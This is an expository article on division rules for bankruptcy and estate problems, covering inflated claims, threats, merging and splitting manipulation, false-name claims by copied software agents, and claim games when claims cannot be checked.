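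They fight more often when the errors are larger. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation as large as the whole pie, the parties agree only 38% of the time. Halving the standard deviation raises this to 70%, and conflict disappears as it approaches zero. Both of these standard deviations are very large, so the model gives no reason to expect frequent conflict over small misunderstandings.

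Both parties would be better off if the claimant took a little less and could prove it. Claiming to have taken less doesn't help, because a claimant who had taken everything would say the same thing.

Repeating the game can help if both parties see the signal. The responder can then fight whenever the signal crosses a known threshold, and both understand that failing to do so would risk permanent conflict. If the signals are informative enough and the players are patient, this can hold the claimant to a modest share. If only the responder sees the signal, the claimant can't tell when the responder should have fought but didn't. The responder would then always be tempted not to fight, and Wolitzky shows that for a broad class of strategies the claimant can't be deterred from taking everything. If a conflict can't be ended once it has begun, the probability that one eventually breaks out approaches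 100%, whoever sees the signal.

A claimant in Wolitzky's model takes something, as when a factory pollutes or a state builds military installations on a disputed island, whereas a claimant in a bankruptcy asserts that it is owed something. Wolitzky's responder is unsure how much is left, not who is entitled to it. In an ordinary negotiation over money, both sides can see the proposed split. Even in Wolitzky's model, there is an equilibrium without conflict if the claimant can offer a payment that is large enough and visible to the responder. The 38% is therefore not an estimate of how often creditors will fail to agree.

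The reason for the conflict does apply to false claims about entitlements. A party that pays every claim it can't check gives others a reason to claim more, so it has to refuse some claims, and some of those refusals will end negotiations that could have succeeded. Shared evidence probably matters here too. If B privately discovers that A's invoice is false but settles without saying so to avoid a dispute, A learns nothing that would discourage it from sending another. Wolitzky makes a similar point about companies and governments that hide the fact that they have been hacked.

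### What inflated claims hide

Divisions were based on claims because claims were supposed to reflect entitlements. If A and B both claim 120, their claims no longer contain any information about who is entitled to what. The proportional rule then gives them 60 each, the same as an equal split made without asking for claims.

In the contest model this can happen completely, because entitlements don't appear anywhere in its solution. The split depends instead on how much it costs each side to claim. Hillman and Long's formulas for contestants who value a prize differently can be adapted to this case. If each unit claimed costs A 0.5 and B 0.25, A gets 40 and B gets 80, which happens to match what honest claims would give them under the proportional rule. But if A has the better lawyers and the costs are reversed, A gets 80 and B gets 40. In both cases, they spend about 53 of the 120 between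 them.

A threat leaves more of this information intact. When A threatened to destroy B's fallback in the earlier example, both claims were still true, so an arbitrator who knew about the threat could have ignored it and worked out the honest division. An arbitrator who suspects claims are inflated can't work out the honest division without knowing by how much. If the arbitrator assumes everyone has doubled their claims and halves them all, an honest claim of 60 counts as 30. Honest claimants would then have to exaggerate to be treated fairly.

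Also, rules that stop people from inflating their claims can prevent the goods from being put to their best use. Lariviere and Cachon's *Capacity Choice and Allocation* models a supplier that rations stock among retailers, each of which privately knows how much it needs. A broad class of rationing rules leads the retailers to order more than they need. Other rules lead them to order exactly what they need, but none of those rules maximises the retailers' total profits.

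### Weak points in this case

The most serious objection is that making a claim may use no resources, in which case the waste in the contest model disappears. A and B would both claim the full 120 and get equal shares, as happens under many rules when nobody can check claims. That is unfair to B, but the two of them still receive the whole estate.

Even when claiming is costly, inflation doesn't account for all of the spending. In the first row of the table, A and B each spend 30 to claim 120, but B is entitled to 120, so B's claim is true. Honest claims of 60 and 120 would have cost 45 at the same rate, so A's exaggeration adds only 15. Half of the estate is a fair measure of the waste only if neither party has a real claim, as when two impostors fight over an inheritance. It is too low if the parties also have to spend money investigating each other.

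Inflated claims can also do damage when people change the facts to support them. Some factories, for example, produced a greenhouse gas to earn credits for destroying it. Such cases weaken the argument that inflated claims only move money, but they arise only where somebody pays for the thing being claimed.

The comparison also has to include what people spend on making threats. The contest formula also applies if A and B buy weapons instead of legal advice. If their shares of the estate depend on their shares of total military spending, they again waste half of it. Hillman and Long mention this possibility for monopolies that rest on force, where the resources go into a war over who will be the monopolist. If the weapons are used, the damage is a further loss on top of the spending. Threats can also escalate as claims do, since B has every reason to answer A's weapons with its own.

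In Wolitzky's model, the claimant holds back only because of the threat that the responder will start a costly conflict. An agreement that took away the responder's ability to refuse would remove one kind of harmful pressure, but it would also leave the claimant free to take whatever it liked.

The two tactics can also support each other. A party that says "pay me or I will hurt you" looks like an extortionist, but it looks like a creditor enforcing a right if it says "pay me what you owe or I will take action." An inflated grievance can therefore serve as a pretext for a threat, and a party that can carry out threats gains more from having a grievance.

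The proportional solution for bargaining with claims illustrates this. When B had a fallback of 30, A's threat to destroy it raised A's award from 36 to 40. If A falsely claims 120 instead of making the threat, it gets about 51, and if it does both, it gets 60. Using both tactics therefore gains A 24, compared with roughly 19 for the sum of their separate gains. The false claim raises A's award more than the threat does, but only because B has so little to lose. If each tactic increases the gain from the other like this, it is more useful to ask which is easier to stop than which is worse.

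### Where the two views part

One disagreement is about what a division rule can achieve. No rule can by itself make everyone honest, but a rule may stop particular tactics, such as merging or splitting claims.

If rules aren't enough, a lot depends on whether anyone can check the claims. When there are no records, or a claim is about something hard to measure, such as lost opportunities, a negotiator may be safer lying than making a threat.

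Checking and punishing false claims also takes time and money, some of it from honest parties who have to prove what they are owed. A system that deterred every lie might still not be worth having if it used up much of the estate or discouraged people with valid claims from coming forward.

When AI agents negotiate with each other, inflated claims are the more urgent problem if the agents resist threats but believe whatever figure the other side puts forward. Threats are more urgent if the agents ask for evidence before accepting a claim but give in quickly when threatened.

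## Whether a division rule can remove the gain from merging and splitting claims

Only the proportional division rule removes the gain from both merging and splitting claims. It does not, however, stop a party from claiming more than it is owed.

In the running example, with an estate of 120 and claims of 60 and 120, the larger claimant gains under constrained equal awards by splitting its claim in two. Under constrained equal losses, claimants gain by merging instead. Claims of 60, 60 and 120 exceed the estate by 120, so each claimant loses 40 and the awards are 20, 20 and 80. If the two smaller claimants merge, there are two claims of 120 and each receives 60, so the pair collects 60 instead of 40.

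The table shows what the manipulating side collects in each case.

| Rule | One claim of 120, against a claim of 60 | The same claim filed as two of 60 | Two claims of 60, against a claim of 120 | The same two claims merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Constrained equal losses | 90 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Proportional | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |

A rule is *merging-proof* if no group of claimants can gain by pooling its claims into one, and *splitting-proof* if no claimant can gain by dividing its claim among several names. Constrained equal awards is merging-proof but not splitting-proof, and the reverse is true of constrained equal losses.

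Constrained equal awards divides the estate equally among the named claimants, so claimants can gain by splitting their claims under more names. Constrained equal losses divides the shortfall equally instead, so they can gain by merging their claims under fewer names. De Frutos (1999) proves in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* that when one rule divides the estate the way another divides the shortfall, one is merging-proof exactly when the other is splitting-proof.

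Whether merging or splitting is the greater danger depends on who the claimants are. In de Frutos's examples, a married couple can present themselves as one creditor, and a bank can divide a claim among its subsidiaries. People who simply own debt issued by the bankrupt firm may find it easy to merge their claims but impossible to split them.

### Why only the proportional rule resists both

O'Neill proved in 1982 that the proportional rule is the only one that meets four conditions: merging or splitting claims never changes the total that the parties involved receive; equal claims get equal awards; adding a claimant with a claim of zero changes nothing for the others; and there is at least one point at which a small change in the claims doesn't make the awards jump. De Frutos showed that the first condition alone is enough to single out the proportional rule, provided that awards are never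 negative and add up to the estate.

The main argument of the proof can be shown with claims of 60 and 120 on a total of 120. If the rule prevents any gain from merging or splitting, the larger claimant can file two claims of 60 without changing its total award. There are then three equal claims, so each receives 40, and the original awards must have been 40 and 80, in proportion to the claims. The same argument works whenever all the claims are multiples of a common unit, because each claim can be split into units that receive equal awards. For a claim that doesn't fit, de Frutos bounds its award between those of a slightly smaller and a slightly larger claim that do.

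The proof relies on equal claims getting equal awards, but de Frutos derives that from the first condition instead of assuming it. Anyone who can choose a name can exploit a rule that favours certain names. Suppose a rule gives the whole estate to the creditor with the lowest number on a list. If the creditors are numbered 2, 3 and 4, creditor 3 gets nothing. But if creditor 3 transfers half its claim to an accomplice listed as number 1, the two together get everything.

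*Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) uses a much weaker condition, under which claimants may merge only if they are identical and split only into identical claimants. The proportional rule is still the only rule that satisfies this condition together with either claim monotonicity or continuity.

### Rules that resist one tactic

If only one of the tactics is feasible, a designer has more choice. De Frutos looks at *parametric rules*, under which a claimant with claim c receives

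h(λ, c)

where h is the same function for everyone and λ is a number chosen so that the awards add up to the estate. A higher λ never lowers an award, and a claim of zero always receives zero. For constrained equal awards, h is the smaller of c and λ. For the proportional rule, h is λ × c. The economist H. Peyton Young had shown that these are exactly the rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally and are *consistent*. Consistency means that if some claimants leave with their awards and the rule divides what remains among the others, the others get the same as before.

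According to de Frutos, a parametric rule is splitting-proof if and only if h is convex in the claim for every λ, meaning that each further unit claimed adds at least as much to the award as the one before. It is merging-proof if and only if h is concave in the claim for every λ, so that each further unit adds no more than the one before. Constrained equal losses is splitting-proof because it awards nothing up to a threshold and then gives one unit for each further unit claimed, which makes h convex. Constrained equal awards is merging-proof because it awards claims in full up to a cap and gives nothing for units above it, which makes h concave. The proportional rule is both splitting-proof and merging-proof because its h is linear.

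To see why the shape matters, suppose a claimant splits a claim of x + y into claims of x and y. Hold λ where it was, and suppose the two parts together would get no more than the whole did:

h(λ, x) + h(λ, y) ≤ h(λ, x + y)

At the old λ, the awards now total no more than the estate. To use up the whole estate, λ must stay the same or rise, so nobody else gets less than before, and the claimant who split gets no more. If the inequality is always reversed, the same reasoning shows that merging claims never increases their combined award.

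The argument uses only this inequality, called *superadditivity*. Ju (2003), in *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems*, studied manipulation in pairs, in which one claim becomes two or two become one. Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2006), in *Progressivity, Inequality Reduction and Merging-Proofness in Taxation*, restate the result that a parametric rule resists splitting in pairs exactly when it is superadditive. Pairs are enough here because a claimant can get five names by splitting in two four times.

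Convexity guarantees superadditivity but isn't necessary for it, so the "only if" in de Frutos's theorem is too strong. Consider a rule that, at some value of λ, awards nothing on claims up to 60. The award then rises one for one with the claim, reaches 30 at a claim of 90, stays there until the claim reaches 150, and then rises one for one again. This curve isn't convex, because it flattens after rising, but splitting a claim never increases the total award. For example, two claims of 75 get 15 each, which is the same total as one claim of 150 gets.

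Ju and Moreno-Ternero write about taxes, where people want a smaller share rather than a larger one, so a rule they call merging-proof corresponds to a splitting-proof rule for awards. They show that if a tax rule is consistent and continuous, and people with higher incomes pay at least as high a rate, nobody can reduce their tax by merging incomes. The equivalent result for awards is that nobody gains by splitting a claim if larger claims receive at least as high a percentage as smaller ones. This test is easy to apply, but some splitting-proof rules fail it. The curve above fails because a claim of 90 receives a third of its amount and a claim of 120 receives only a quarter.

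The choice of which tactic to block also affects honest claimants. De Frutos finds that consistent merging-proof rules range from constrained equal awards, the most equal in what people receive, to the proportional rule. Consistent splitting-proof rules range from the proportional rule to constrained equal losses, the most equal in what people lose. A court worried that banks will split claims among their subsidiaries would therefore have to protect small creditors less, even if no bank ever tried to split a claim.

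### A family of rules between equal awards and equal losses

Some rules resist merging in some cases and splitting in others. The best known is the *Talmud rule*, Aumann and Maschler's extension of the contested garment rule to any number of claimants. It applies constrained equal awards to half of each claim until everyone has received half of their claim, and then works like constrained equal losses.

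De Frutos gives an example with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400. If the estate is 400, the largest claimant gets 125. By filing two claims of 200 instead, it would get 87.5 on each, or 175 in total. If the estate is 700, the two smallest claimants get 50 and about 117. If they merged their claims, they would get 200 together, about 33 more than they get separately.

Moreno-Ternero (2007), in *Bankruptcy rules and coalitional manipulation*, extended the analysis to a whole family of rules, in which a number θ between 0 and 1 replaces the half. If C is the total of the claims, a claimant with claim c receives:

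min(θc, α) if E ≤ θC

max(θc, c − β) if E > θC

Here α and β are whatever numbers make the awards add up to the estate. Setting θ to 1 gives constrained equal awards, 0 gives constrained equal losses, and one half gives the Talmud rule.

According to Zumer and colleagues' summary, such a rule is merging-proof when the ratio of the estate to total claims, E/C, is below θ, and splitting-proof when it is above θ. Merging and splitting do not change E or C, so the same formula applies before and after. Merging cannot increase the total award below θ because the first formula, which applies there, is concave in the claim, and splitting cannot increase it above θ because the second formula is convex.

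In the running example, the estate is 120 and the claims are 60 and 120, so E/C is two thirds. The Talmud rule gives 90 to the larger claimant, who would get only 80 by splitting the claim.

When E/C is exactly θ, the rule removes the gain from both tactics, but each claimant then receives the fraction θ of its claim, which is the proportional division. Setting θ equal to E/C in every case would therefore produce the proportional rule. The family is more useful to a court that knows roughly what share of debts its bankrupt firms can pay. If that share is usually between 20% and 40%, a θ of 0.1 would remove the gain from splitting in nearly all cases, and a θ of 0.5 would do the same for merging.

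### Effects on the other claimants

A merging-proof rule guarantees that claimants who merge don't gain, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how the merger affects each of the others. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2023) show in *Remarks on solidarity in bankruptcy problems when agents merge or split* that these effects can matter. They construct a merging-proof rule that divides proportionally if no claim is larger than 10, and otherwise uses constrained equal awards.

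In their example, an estate of 12 faces claims of 10, 6, 5 and 3. The awards are 5, 3, 2.5 and 1.5. If the second and third claimants merge, they have a claim of 11, so the rule changes to constrained equal awards. The merged claimant gets 4.5, which is 1 less than the two got in total when separate. The first claimant's award also falls, from 5 to 4.5, but the fourth's doubles from 1.5 to 3.

The fourth claimant could therefore pay the other two 1.25 to merge. All three would gain at the first claimant's expense, even though the rule is formally merging-proof.

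Calleja and colleagues prove that this can't happen under a rule that satisfies *solidarity*, which requires that when new claimants arrive, with or without a change in the estate, the existing claimants all gain or all lose. Every parametric rule satisfies it. Under constrained equal awards, for example, a merger never leaves any of the other claimants worse off, so no outsider has a reason to pay for a merger at other outsiders' expense. *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* shows that constrained equal awards is the only rule that provides this stronger protection and also keeps its chosen division whenever the set of possible divisions shrinks but still includes that one.

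Solidarity matters more when several firms fail at once and owe each other money. Calleja and colleagues note that firms may then gain by merging even if each bankrupt firm pays its creditors by a merging-proof rule. The firms can't gain by merging if the rules also protect everyone outside the merger.

### Moving claims between existing claimants

Claimants can also manipulate a division by moving claims among themselves while keeping the number of claimants the same. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) studies rules under which no group can change its total award in this way. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced this property, called *reallocation-proofness*.

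The constrained equal awards rule lets claimants gain by transferring claims among themselves. In an example from Ju and colleagues, scaled up to an estate of 120, the claims are 20, 60 and 60, and the awards are 20, 50 and 50. If the second claimant transfers 20 of its claim to the first, the claims become 40, 40 and 60, and everyone gets 40. The first two now have 80 between them instead of 70, so the first can pay the second enough to leave both better off.

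Ju and colleagues prove that with three or more claimants, the proportional rule is the only one that is reallocation-proof, distributes exactly the estate, gives nothing for a claim of zero and never gives a negative award. The proof has three steps and holds the estate E and the total of the claims C fixed.

First, each claimant's award depends only on its own claim. If the others move claims around among themselves, their total award stays the same, so the remaining claimant's award does too. Let wᵢ(x) be claimant i's award for a claim of x.

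Second, suppose claimant i has a claim of x and claimant j has a claim of y. If i transfers its whole claim to j, then i gets nothing and j gets wⱼ(x + y). The pair's total can't have changed, so:

wᵢ(x) + wⱼ(y) = wⱼ(x + y)

Setting y to zero gives wᵢ(x) = wⱼ(x), which means that the same function w applies to everyone. The equation then becomes:

w(x) + w(y) = w(x + y)

Awards are therefore additive in claims.

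Third, since awards are never negative, additivity means that a larger claim never gets less. A claimant with every claim gets the whole estate, so by additivity a claimant with half of them gets half the estate, and one with two fifths gets two fifths. This settles the award for every fraction. Since a larger claim never gets less, the values in between must lie on the same straight line:

w(x) = E × x / C

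The second step requires a third claimant. With only two, x + y always equals C, and the equation means only that their awards add up to the estate. The pair already receives all the money, so it has nobody to take more from. Every rule that hands out the full estate, including constrained equal awards, is therefore reallocation-proof with two claimants. With a third, x + y can vary, and the pair could gain at the third claimant's expense.

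Two real claimants are enough if they can split their claims, because splitting adds a third claimant on paper. Ju and colleagues show that a rule resists both merging and splitting exactly when it is reallocation-proof, gives nothing for a zero claim, and doesn't change anyone else's award when a claimant with a zero claim joins or leaves.

These extra conditions exclude some simple rules. Dividing the estate equally, regardless of claims, is reallocation-proof because moving claims around doesn't change anyone's share. But it pays something for a claim of zero, so a claimant can gain a lot by adding names. Ju and colleagues show that a mixed rule, which divides, say, a fifth of the estate equally and the rest in proportion to claims, is also reallocation-proof, but each added name still collects a share of that fifth.

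Ju and colleagues also show that it is enough to rule out transfers between two claimants at a time. These transfers are probably the most realistic concern, since two creditors can arrange one more easily than ten can.

### Raising the total of the claims

These theorems all assume that the total of the claims is fixed. When a bank divides a loan among its subsidiaries, the bankrupt firm still owes the same amount. But if A claims 120 instead of 60, the total rises from 180 to 240, and the proofs no longer apply. So the proportional rule is "non-manipulable" in de Frutos's sense even though A gains 20 by exaggerating.

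Protection against splitting is also in tension with protection against exaggeration. Under the proportional rule, only a party's total claim matters, however many names it uses, so splitting gains nothing, but every additional unit claimed brings in more money. Rules that limit the gain from exaggeration usually limit what each claimant can get, and a party can get around that limit by claiming under several names if the court can't tell that they belong to the same party.

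Under the contested garment rule, for example, A can never get more than 60 in its own name against B's claim of 120, no matter how much it claims. But if A files two claims of 120 under different names, the Talmud rule divides the estate equally among three claims and A collects 80. With nine names it collects 108. A cap on claims at the size of the estate has the same weakness. Under the proportional rule, A could get 108 without a cap by claiming 1,080, and it can still get 108 with a cap by filing nine claims of 120 under different names.

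A cap on claims can make a splitting-proof rule vulnerable to splitting. Suppose A is truly owed 60 and B is truly owed 240, and a court divides 120 proportionally after capping each claim at 120. B gets 80. If B instead files two claims of 120, neither is reduced and B gets 96, the same as it would have received without the cap. An honest claimant therefore has a reason to split its claim to avoid a cap aimed at inflated claims.

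Exaggeration can also weaken the Talmud rule's protection against splitting. With true claims of 60 and 120, E/C is two thirds and splitting isn't profitable. If A claims 240 instead of 60, E/C drops to one third, which is below one half, and splitting becomes profitable.

A creditor can also inflate a claim by misstating its rank. According to *Priority and Proportionality in Bankruptcy*, real bankruptcy rules put creditors into groups, pay the groups in order of priority, and divide the money proportionally within each group. Ju and colleagues show that with priorities between types of claim, this is the only arrangement that resists transfers between pairs of creditors. But they take each claim's type as given. Suppose senior and junior claims come to 90 each and the estate is 120. The senior creditors get 90, and a junior creditor owed 60 gets 20. If that creditor can pass its claim off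 as senior, it gets 48 without exaggerating the amount.

### Software agents and false names

To use a false name, a person normally has to find an accomplice or set up a company, which takes some effort and leaves traces. A software agent can be copied in moments, and each copy can file its own claim and negotiate separately. So a rule that is acceptable among a few known creditors may be a poor choice for agents that anyone can create.

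Computer scientists call the use of several identities by one party *false-name manipulation*, and have studied it in weighted voting, where players have different numbers of votes and share a payoff according to their power. A player that splits its votes between two names may receive less in total, and with n players its payoff can fall by a factor of (n + 1)/2. Determining whether a profitable split exists is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but the problem is manageable when the numbers of votes are small.

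Neither obstacle offers much protection when the parties are dividing an estate. Under constrained equal awards, splitting never reduces a claimant's total, so an agent can split its claim without calculating anything.

Having many claimants doesn't remove the gain from splitting either, and can increase it. Suppose an estate of 1,200 faces ten claims of 60 and ten of 120. Constrained equal awards pays 60 on each. If one of the larger claimants files two claims of 60 instead, it collects about 114, nearly its full claim. In the two-person example, the same split raised its award only to 80. The extra claim lowers the award on every claim from 60 to about 57, but with 20 claimants, the others bear most of that reduction.

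Some other rules become less vulnerable to merging and splitting as the number of claimants grows. Under the *random arrival rule*, claimants arrive in random order, each is paid in full until the money runs out, and the award is the average over all possible orders. According to Thomson's survey, these awards approach the proportional ones as the number of claimants grows, provided that the estate isn't too small compared with the claims and no claim is too large compared with the others. But the rule is very hard to compute exactly for large groups, and if the aim is to get close to the proportional division, it is simpler to use the proportional rule.

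The proportional rule has a clear advantage for agents that can be copied, since copying an agent doesn't increase what it can collect on a true claim. Equal division is the worst choice, because an owner who runs nine agents against one honest agent gets 108 out of 120, even if none of the nine is owed anything.

Identity checks can prevent this if they reliably link every agent to the person or company behind it. The court can then add up all the claims with the same owner and treat them as one, which makes constrained equal awards and a cap on claims much safer. Confirming that two agents are different programs or run on different machines isn't enough, because one owner can easily arrange both.

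But adding up claims by owner merges them, and under constrained equal losses claimants gain from merging. Two small creditors could pretend to have a common owner and collect 60 instead of 40. A court using that rule would have to check that claimants who say they share an owner really do, which is a different test from checking that claimants who file separately have different owners.

A perfect record of who owns each claim doesn't prevent real parties from cooperating. In the example with claims of 20, 60 and 60, the first two claimants are different people with valid claims, and they gain 10 by transferring part of a claim between them and sharing the proceeds. To stop that under constrained equal awards, a court would have to ignore recent transfers, which would also affect creditors who sold their claims for ordinary reasons.

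Companies pose a further difficulty because subsidiaries are legally separate even when their owner is known. *Merging-splitting-proofness in financial systems* finds that, among firms with debts to each other, splitting-proofness conflicts with basic legal principles such as the limited liability of shareholders. This is probably because a firm that splits can leave its debts in a part that can't pay them. If so, the gain comes from company law as much as from the division rule, and identifying the owner doesn't remove it.

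An identity check also doesn't stop a real claimant from exaggerating. If A is who it says it is, has one agent and is owed 60, it can still claim 120. Somebody has to examine the debt itself to find the error.

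## What happens when nobody can check a claim

Sometimes nobody can examine the debt behind a claim. The records may be lost or, as with a spoken promise, may never have existed. One view is that such claims should carry no weight and the parties should split the estate equally. The main theoretical support for this view comes from *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems* (Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus, 2012), which analyses what happens when claimants can ask for whatever they like.

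### The claim game

Each claimant announces a claim between zero and a cap that is the same for everyone. A division rule then turns the announcements into awards. Claiming costs nothing, nobody punishes a false claim, and entitlements play no part in the game.

The main theorem covers any rule that meets three conditions. *Efficiency* means the rule hands out the whole estate if the claims add up to at least that much, and pays every claim in full otherwise. *Equal treatment of equals* means equal claims get equal awards. *Order preservation* means a larger claim never gets a smaller award than a smaller claim. The proportional rule, constrained equal awards, constrained equal losses and the contested garment rule all meet these conditions.

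Ashlagi and colleagues prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium then gives equal division. An equilibrium is a set of claims from which nobody can gain by changing only its own claim, and "pure-strategy" means that each claimant picks a definite claim instead of choosing at random. If the cap is M and there are n claimants, each receives:

min(M, E/n)

Suppose three claimants divide an estate of 120, and each can claim at most 120. An equal share is 40. If one claimant is getting only 30, it can raise its claim to 120. Nobody then claims more than it does, so nobody gets a larger award. The largest of three awards that add up to 120 must be at least 40, so this claimant now gets at least 40. Any claimant getting less than 40 can do better in the same way, so in equilibrium everyone gets at least 40. Because the awards add up to 120, each claimant gets exactly 40.

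The argument also works for a lower cap, as long as it is at least 40. If the claims add up to less than the estate, the rule pays them in full, so the claimant who asked for the cap still gets at least 40. With a cap of 30, the three claims cannot add up to 120, so everyone claims 30 and receives it.

Everyone claiming the cap is always an equilibrium. A claimant who asked for less would get no more than the others, and so no more than an equal share.

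Claiming the cap guarantees at least an equal share whatever the others do, so claimants don't have to predict each other's behaviour. For the same reason, the result also holds when claimants choose their claims at random. A party facing inflated claims can protect an equal share by inflating its own, but it may have no such defence against a threat to destroy its fallback. An honest party can claim the cap only if its entitlement is at least that large.

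### Rules that don't preserve order

Ashlagi and colleagues also consider rules that satisfy claim monotonicity instead of order preservation. Under these rules, a claimant never gets less by asking for more, but it might get less than someone with a smaller claim. Every equilibrium still gives equal division when there are two or three claimants, but some of these rules allow unequal equilibria when there are four or more.

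Claim monotonicity restricts only the award of the claimant whose claim changes. Suppose two claimants have different awards in an equilibrium, and the one with the smaller claim raises it to match the other's. Its award can't fall, because of claim monotonicity, and can't rise, because nobody can gain by leaving an equilibrium, so it stays the same. But the two claims are now equal, so the other claimant's award has to change to match. With four claimants, the rule can spread the difference over the remaining two in ways that keep the original division stable, but with three, only one claimant is left to take up the difference, and the conditions rule out an unequal equilibrium.

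*Non-bossiness* closes this gap. It requires that if a claimant changes its claim and its own award stays the same, everyone else's award stays the same too. In the argument above, the first claimant's award stays the same, so the second's must too. The two would then have equal claims but different awards, which equal treatment forbids. All awards must therefore be equal, however many claimants there are.

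The exception matters little for the usual rules, since they all preserve order. Efficiency is a more serious limitation. İnel (2014), in *Nash equilibria in claim based estate division problems*, proves that equal division can be the outcome of every equilibrium only if the rule lets at least one claimant receive more than the others leave unclaimed.

Suppose a mediator dividing 120 gave each party only what the others had left unclaimed. If three parties claimed 10, 20 and 90, each would get its claim, and none could gain by asking for more. The same is true of any claims that add up to 120, so an equal split would be only one of many possible outcomes. Another equilibrium would be for all three to claim 120 and get nothing. Parties who negotiate without an agreed rule are in a similar position, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will get equal shares.

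### What the largest claimant loses

Suppose the estate and the cap are both 120, and three claimants are entitled to 20, 40 and 120. The table shows their awards under four rules, and the lowest claim any of them can make in equilibrium.

| Rule | Awards if all are honest | Awards if all claim 120 | Lowest equilibrium claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 13.3, 26.7 and 80 | 40 each | 120 |
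| Constrained equal awards | 20, 40 and 60 | 40 each | 40 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0, 20 and 100 | 40 each | 120 |
| Talmud | 10, 20 and 90 | 40 each | 80 |

Honest claims produce four quite different divisions, but all four become the same when claimants can claim freely. Under the proportional rule, the two smaller claimants gain 26.7 and 13.3 by exaggerating, and the largest loses 40 despite telling the truth throughout. It can't respond by claiming more because its true claim is already at the cap.

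The smallest claimant receives 40, twice its entitlement. A division rule never awards more than the claim, but it can still award more than the entitlement when the claim is false.

Ashlagi and colleagues conclude that when claims are hard to test, the conflict escalates "to the highest possible level". The last column of the table suggests that this need not happen under every rule. Under constrained equal awards, claims of 40, 40 and 120 are an equilibrium in which only the first claimant lies, by 20. Under the proportional rule, the first two claimants have to add a total of 180 in false claims to reach the same awards. The choice of rule can therefore affect how much people lie even when it doesn't affect what they get. That is a reason to prefer constrained equal awards if lying is costly or damages trust, though everyone claiming 120 is also an equilibrium under that rule.

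### O'Neill's game, with fixed totals

In a different claim game, from O'Neill's 1982 paper, larger entitlements do bring larger awards. According to *Claim games for estate division problems* (Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen, 2013), each claimant in this game claims a fixed total equal to its entitlement and chooses only which parts of the estate to claim. Those who claim the same part share it equally.

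Suppose the estate is a strip of land 120 metres long, and the three claimants can claim 20, 40 and 120 metres of it. The third claims the whole strip, so the other two have to share with the third, but they have enough room to avoid each other. The first gets half of its 20 metres, the second gets half of its 40, and the third gets the remaining 90. If the first two overlapped, each would get only a third of the overlapping stretch, so either could gain by moving.

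The Talmud rule gives these same awards of 10, 20 and 90 when claims are honest. With two claimants, the equilibrium awards always match those of the contested garment rule.

Peters and colleagues extend the game to many other ways of sharing each part. They require that the claimants of a part receive all of it if their claims cover it, that nobody gets more than they claim, that two claimants who each claim a part once share it equally, and that a claimant can always get some of a part by claiming it enough times. If no entitlement exceeds the estate, and the estate is at least half the total of the entitlements, every such method leads to the same set of equilibrium awards. In each equilibrium, one or two claimants claim each part, once each. Every claimant gets at least half of their entitlement, whereas the largest claimant gets less than half under equal division.

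There can still be many possible divisions. If the entitlements are 30, 60 and 90 and the estate is 120, the claimant entitled to 30 can get anything from 15 to 30, depending on how much of its claim overlaps with someone else's. The Talmud rule gives it 15 and the random arrival rule gives it 20, and both are equilibrium outcomes. When the estate is less than half of the total entitlements, the result also depends on how the claimants share each part of the estate.

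The outcome depends on how finely people can divide their claims. Atlamaz, Berden and colleagues (2008), in *Non-Cooperative Solutions for Claims Problems*, let claimants put several claims on one part and share it in proportion to those claims. As the units of claiming get smaller, the equilibrium awards approach the proportional ones, which are 13.3, 26.7 and 80 in the example. If people can divide their claims as finely as they like, each claimant can secure a proportional share by spreading claims across the parts in the same proportions as the others' combined claims. Since everyone can do this, nobody can get more than a proportional share in equilibrium.

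In *Sequential claim games*, Kong and Peters let the players place their claims one after another. They find that claiming the least-claimed parts first can be an equilibrium, as long as the players punish anyone who deviates.

The unequal awards in O'Neill's game depend on the fixed totals, so they don't show that claims matter when nobody can check them. Somebody has to know that the first claimant is entitled to 20 and prevent it from claiming more. If it could claim the whole strip, its award would rise from 10 to about 53. If the second claimant also claimed the whole strip, all three would get 40, as in the game of free claims. O'Neill's game is a better model of a dispute in which everybody accepts how much each party can claim but the parties still compete for particular assets.

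### Whether uncheckable claims should count for nothing

If everyone will exaggerate until the awards are equal, it seems better to divide the estate equally from the start, because the outcome is the same and nobody has to lie. Equal division also protects people who would have been honest. If the first claimant claims its true 20 while the other two claim 120 each, the proportional rule gives it only 9.2.

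The case for ignoring claims depends partly on people exaggerating as much as the theory predicts. Suppose that each claimant adds half to its true claim, subject to the cap, so that the claims are 30, 60 and 120. The proportional awards are then 17.1, 34.3 and 68.6, which are much closer to the honest proportional division than 40 each would be. Claims like these are false but still informative, and a court that ignored them would harm the largest claimant more than the exaggeration does.

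The true size of a claim may be common knowledge among the parties even if a court can't check it. Zumer and colleagues describe a 1999 result about taxes by Nir Dagan and colleagues. An authority that knows nobody's income can apply any tax rule if all the taxpayers know each other's incomes and report them. But the result assumes that nobody can overstate an income, whereas claimants gain by overstating their claims.

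The equal-division theorem also requires the same cap for everyone, but the most that people can plausibly claim often differs. Suppose the first two claimants are small firms that can plausibly claim no more than 60 each, while the third can claim 120. If all claim their limits, the proportional rule gives them 30, 30 and 60, while constrained equal awards still gives them 40 each. The choice of rule matters again, and the parties have a reason to argue about the limits.

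Unequal limits improve the division if they reflect entitlements. In this example, they help restore a larger award to the third claimant, who is entitled to more. But the limits may instead reflect size or reputation. A large firm can make a large loss sound plausible whether or not it suffered one, and a small firm with a genuine loss of 120 may not be believed.

A court could instead set weights based on public facts. Yamamoto (2024), in *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems*, derives the *weighted constrained equal awards* rule from a condition meant to stop retailers from inflating their orders, together with other standard conditions. This rule caps each claimant's award at a common amount multiplied by its weight. If three claimants with weights of 1, 1 and 2 each claimed 120, they would receive 30, 30 and 60. Claimants can't increase their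 weights by claiming more, but choosing the weights can be as contentious as judging the claims.

Equal division also rewards anyone who files claims under extra names, so even a rule that ignores the size of claims needs somebody to check who is a party to the division.

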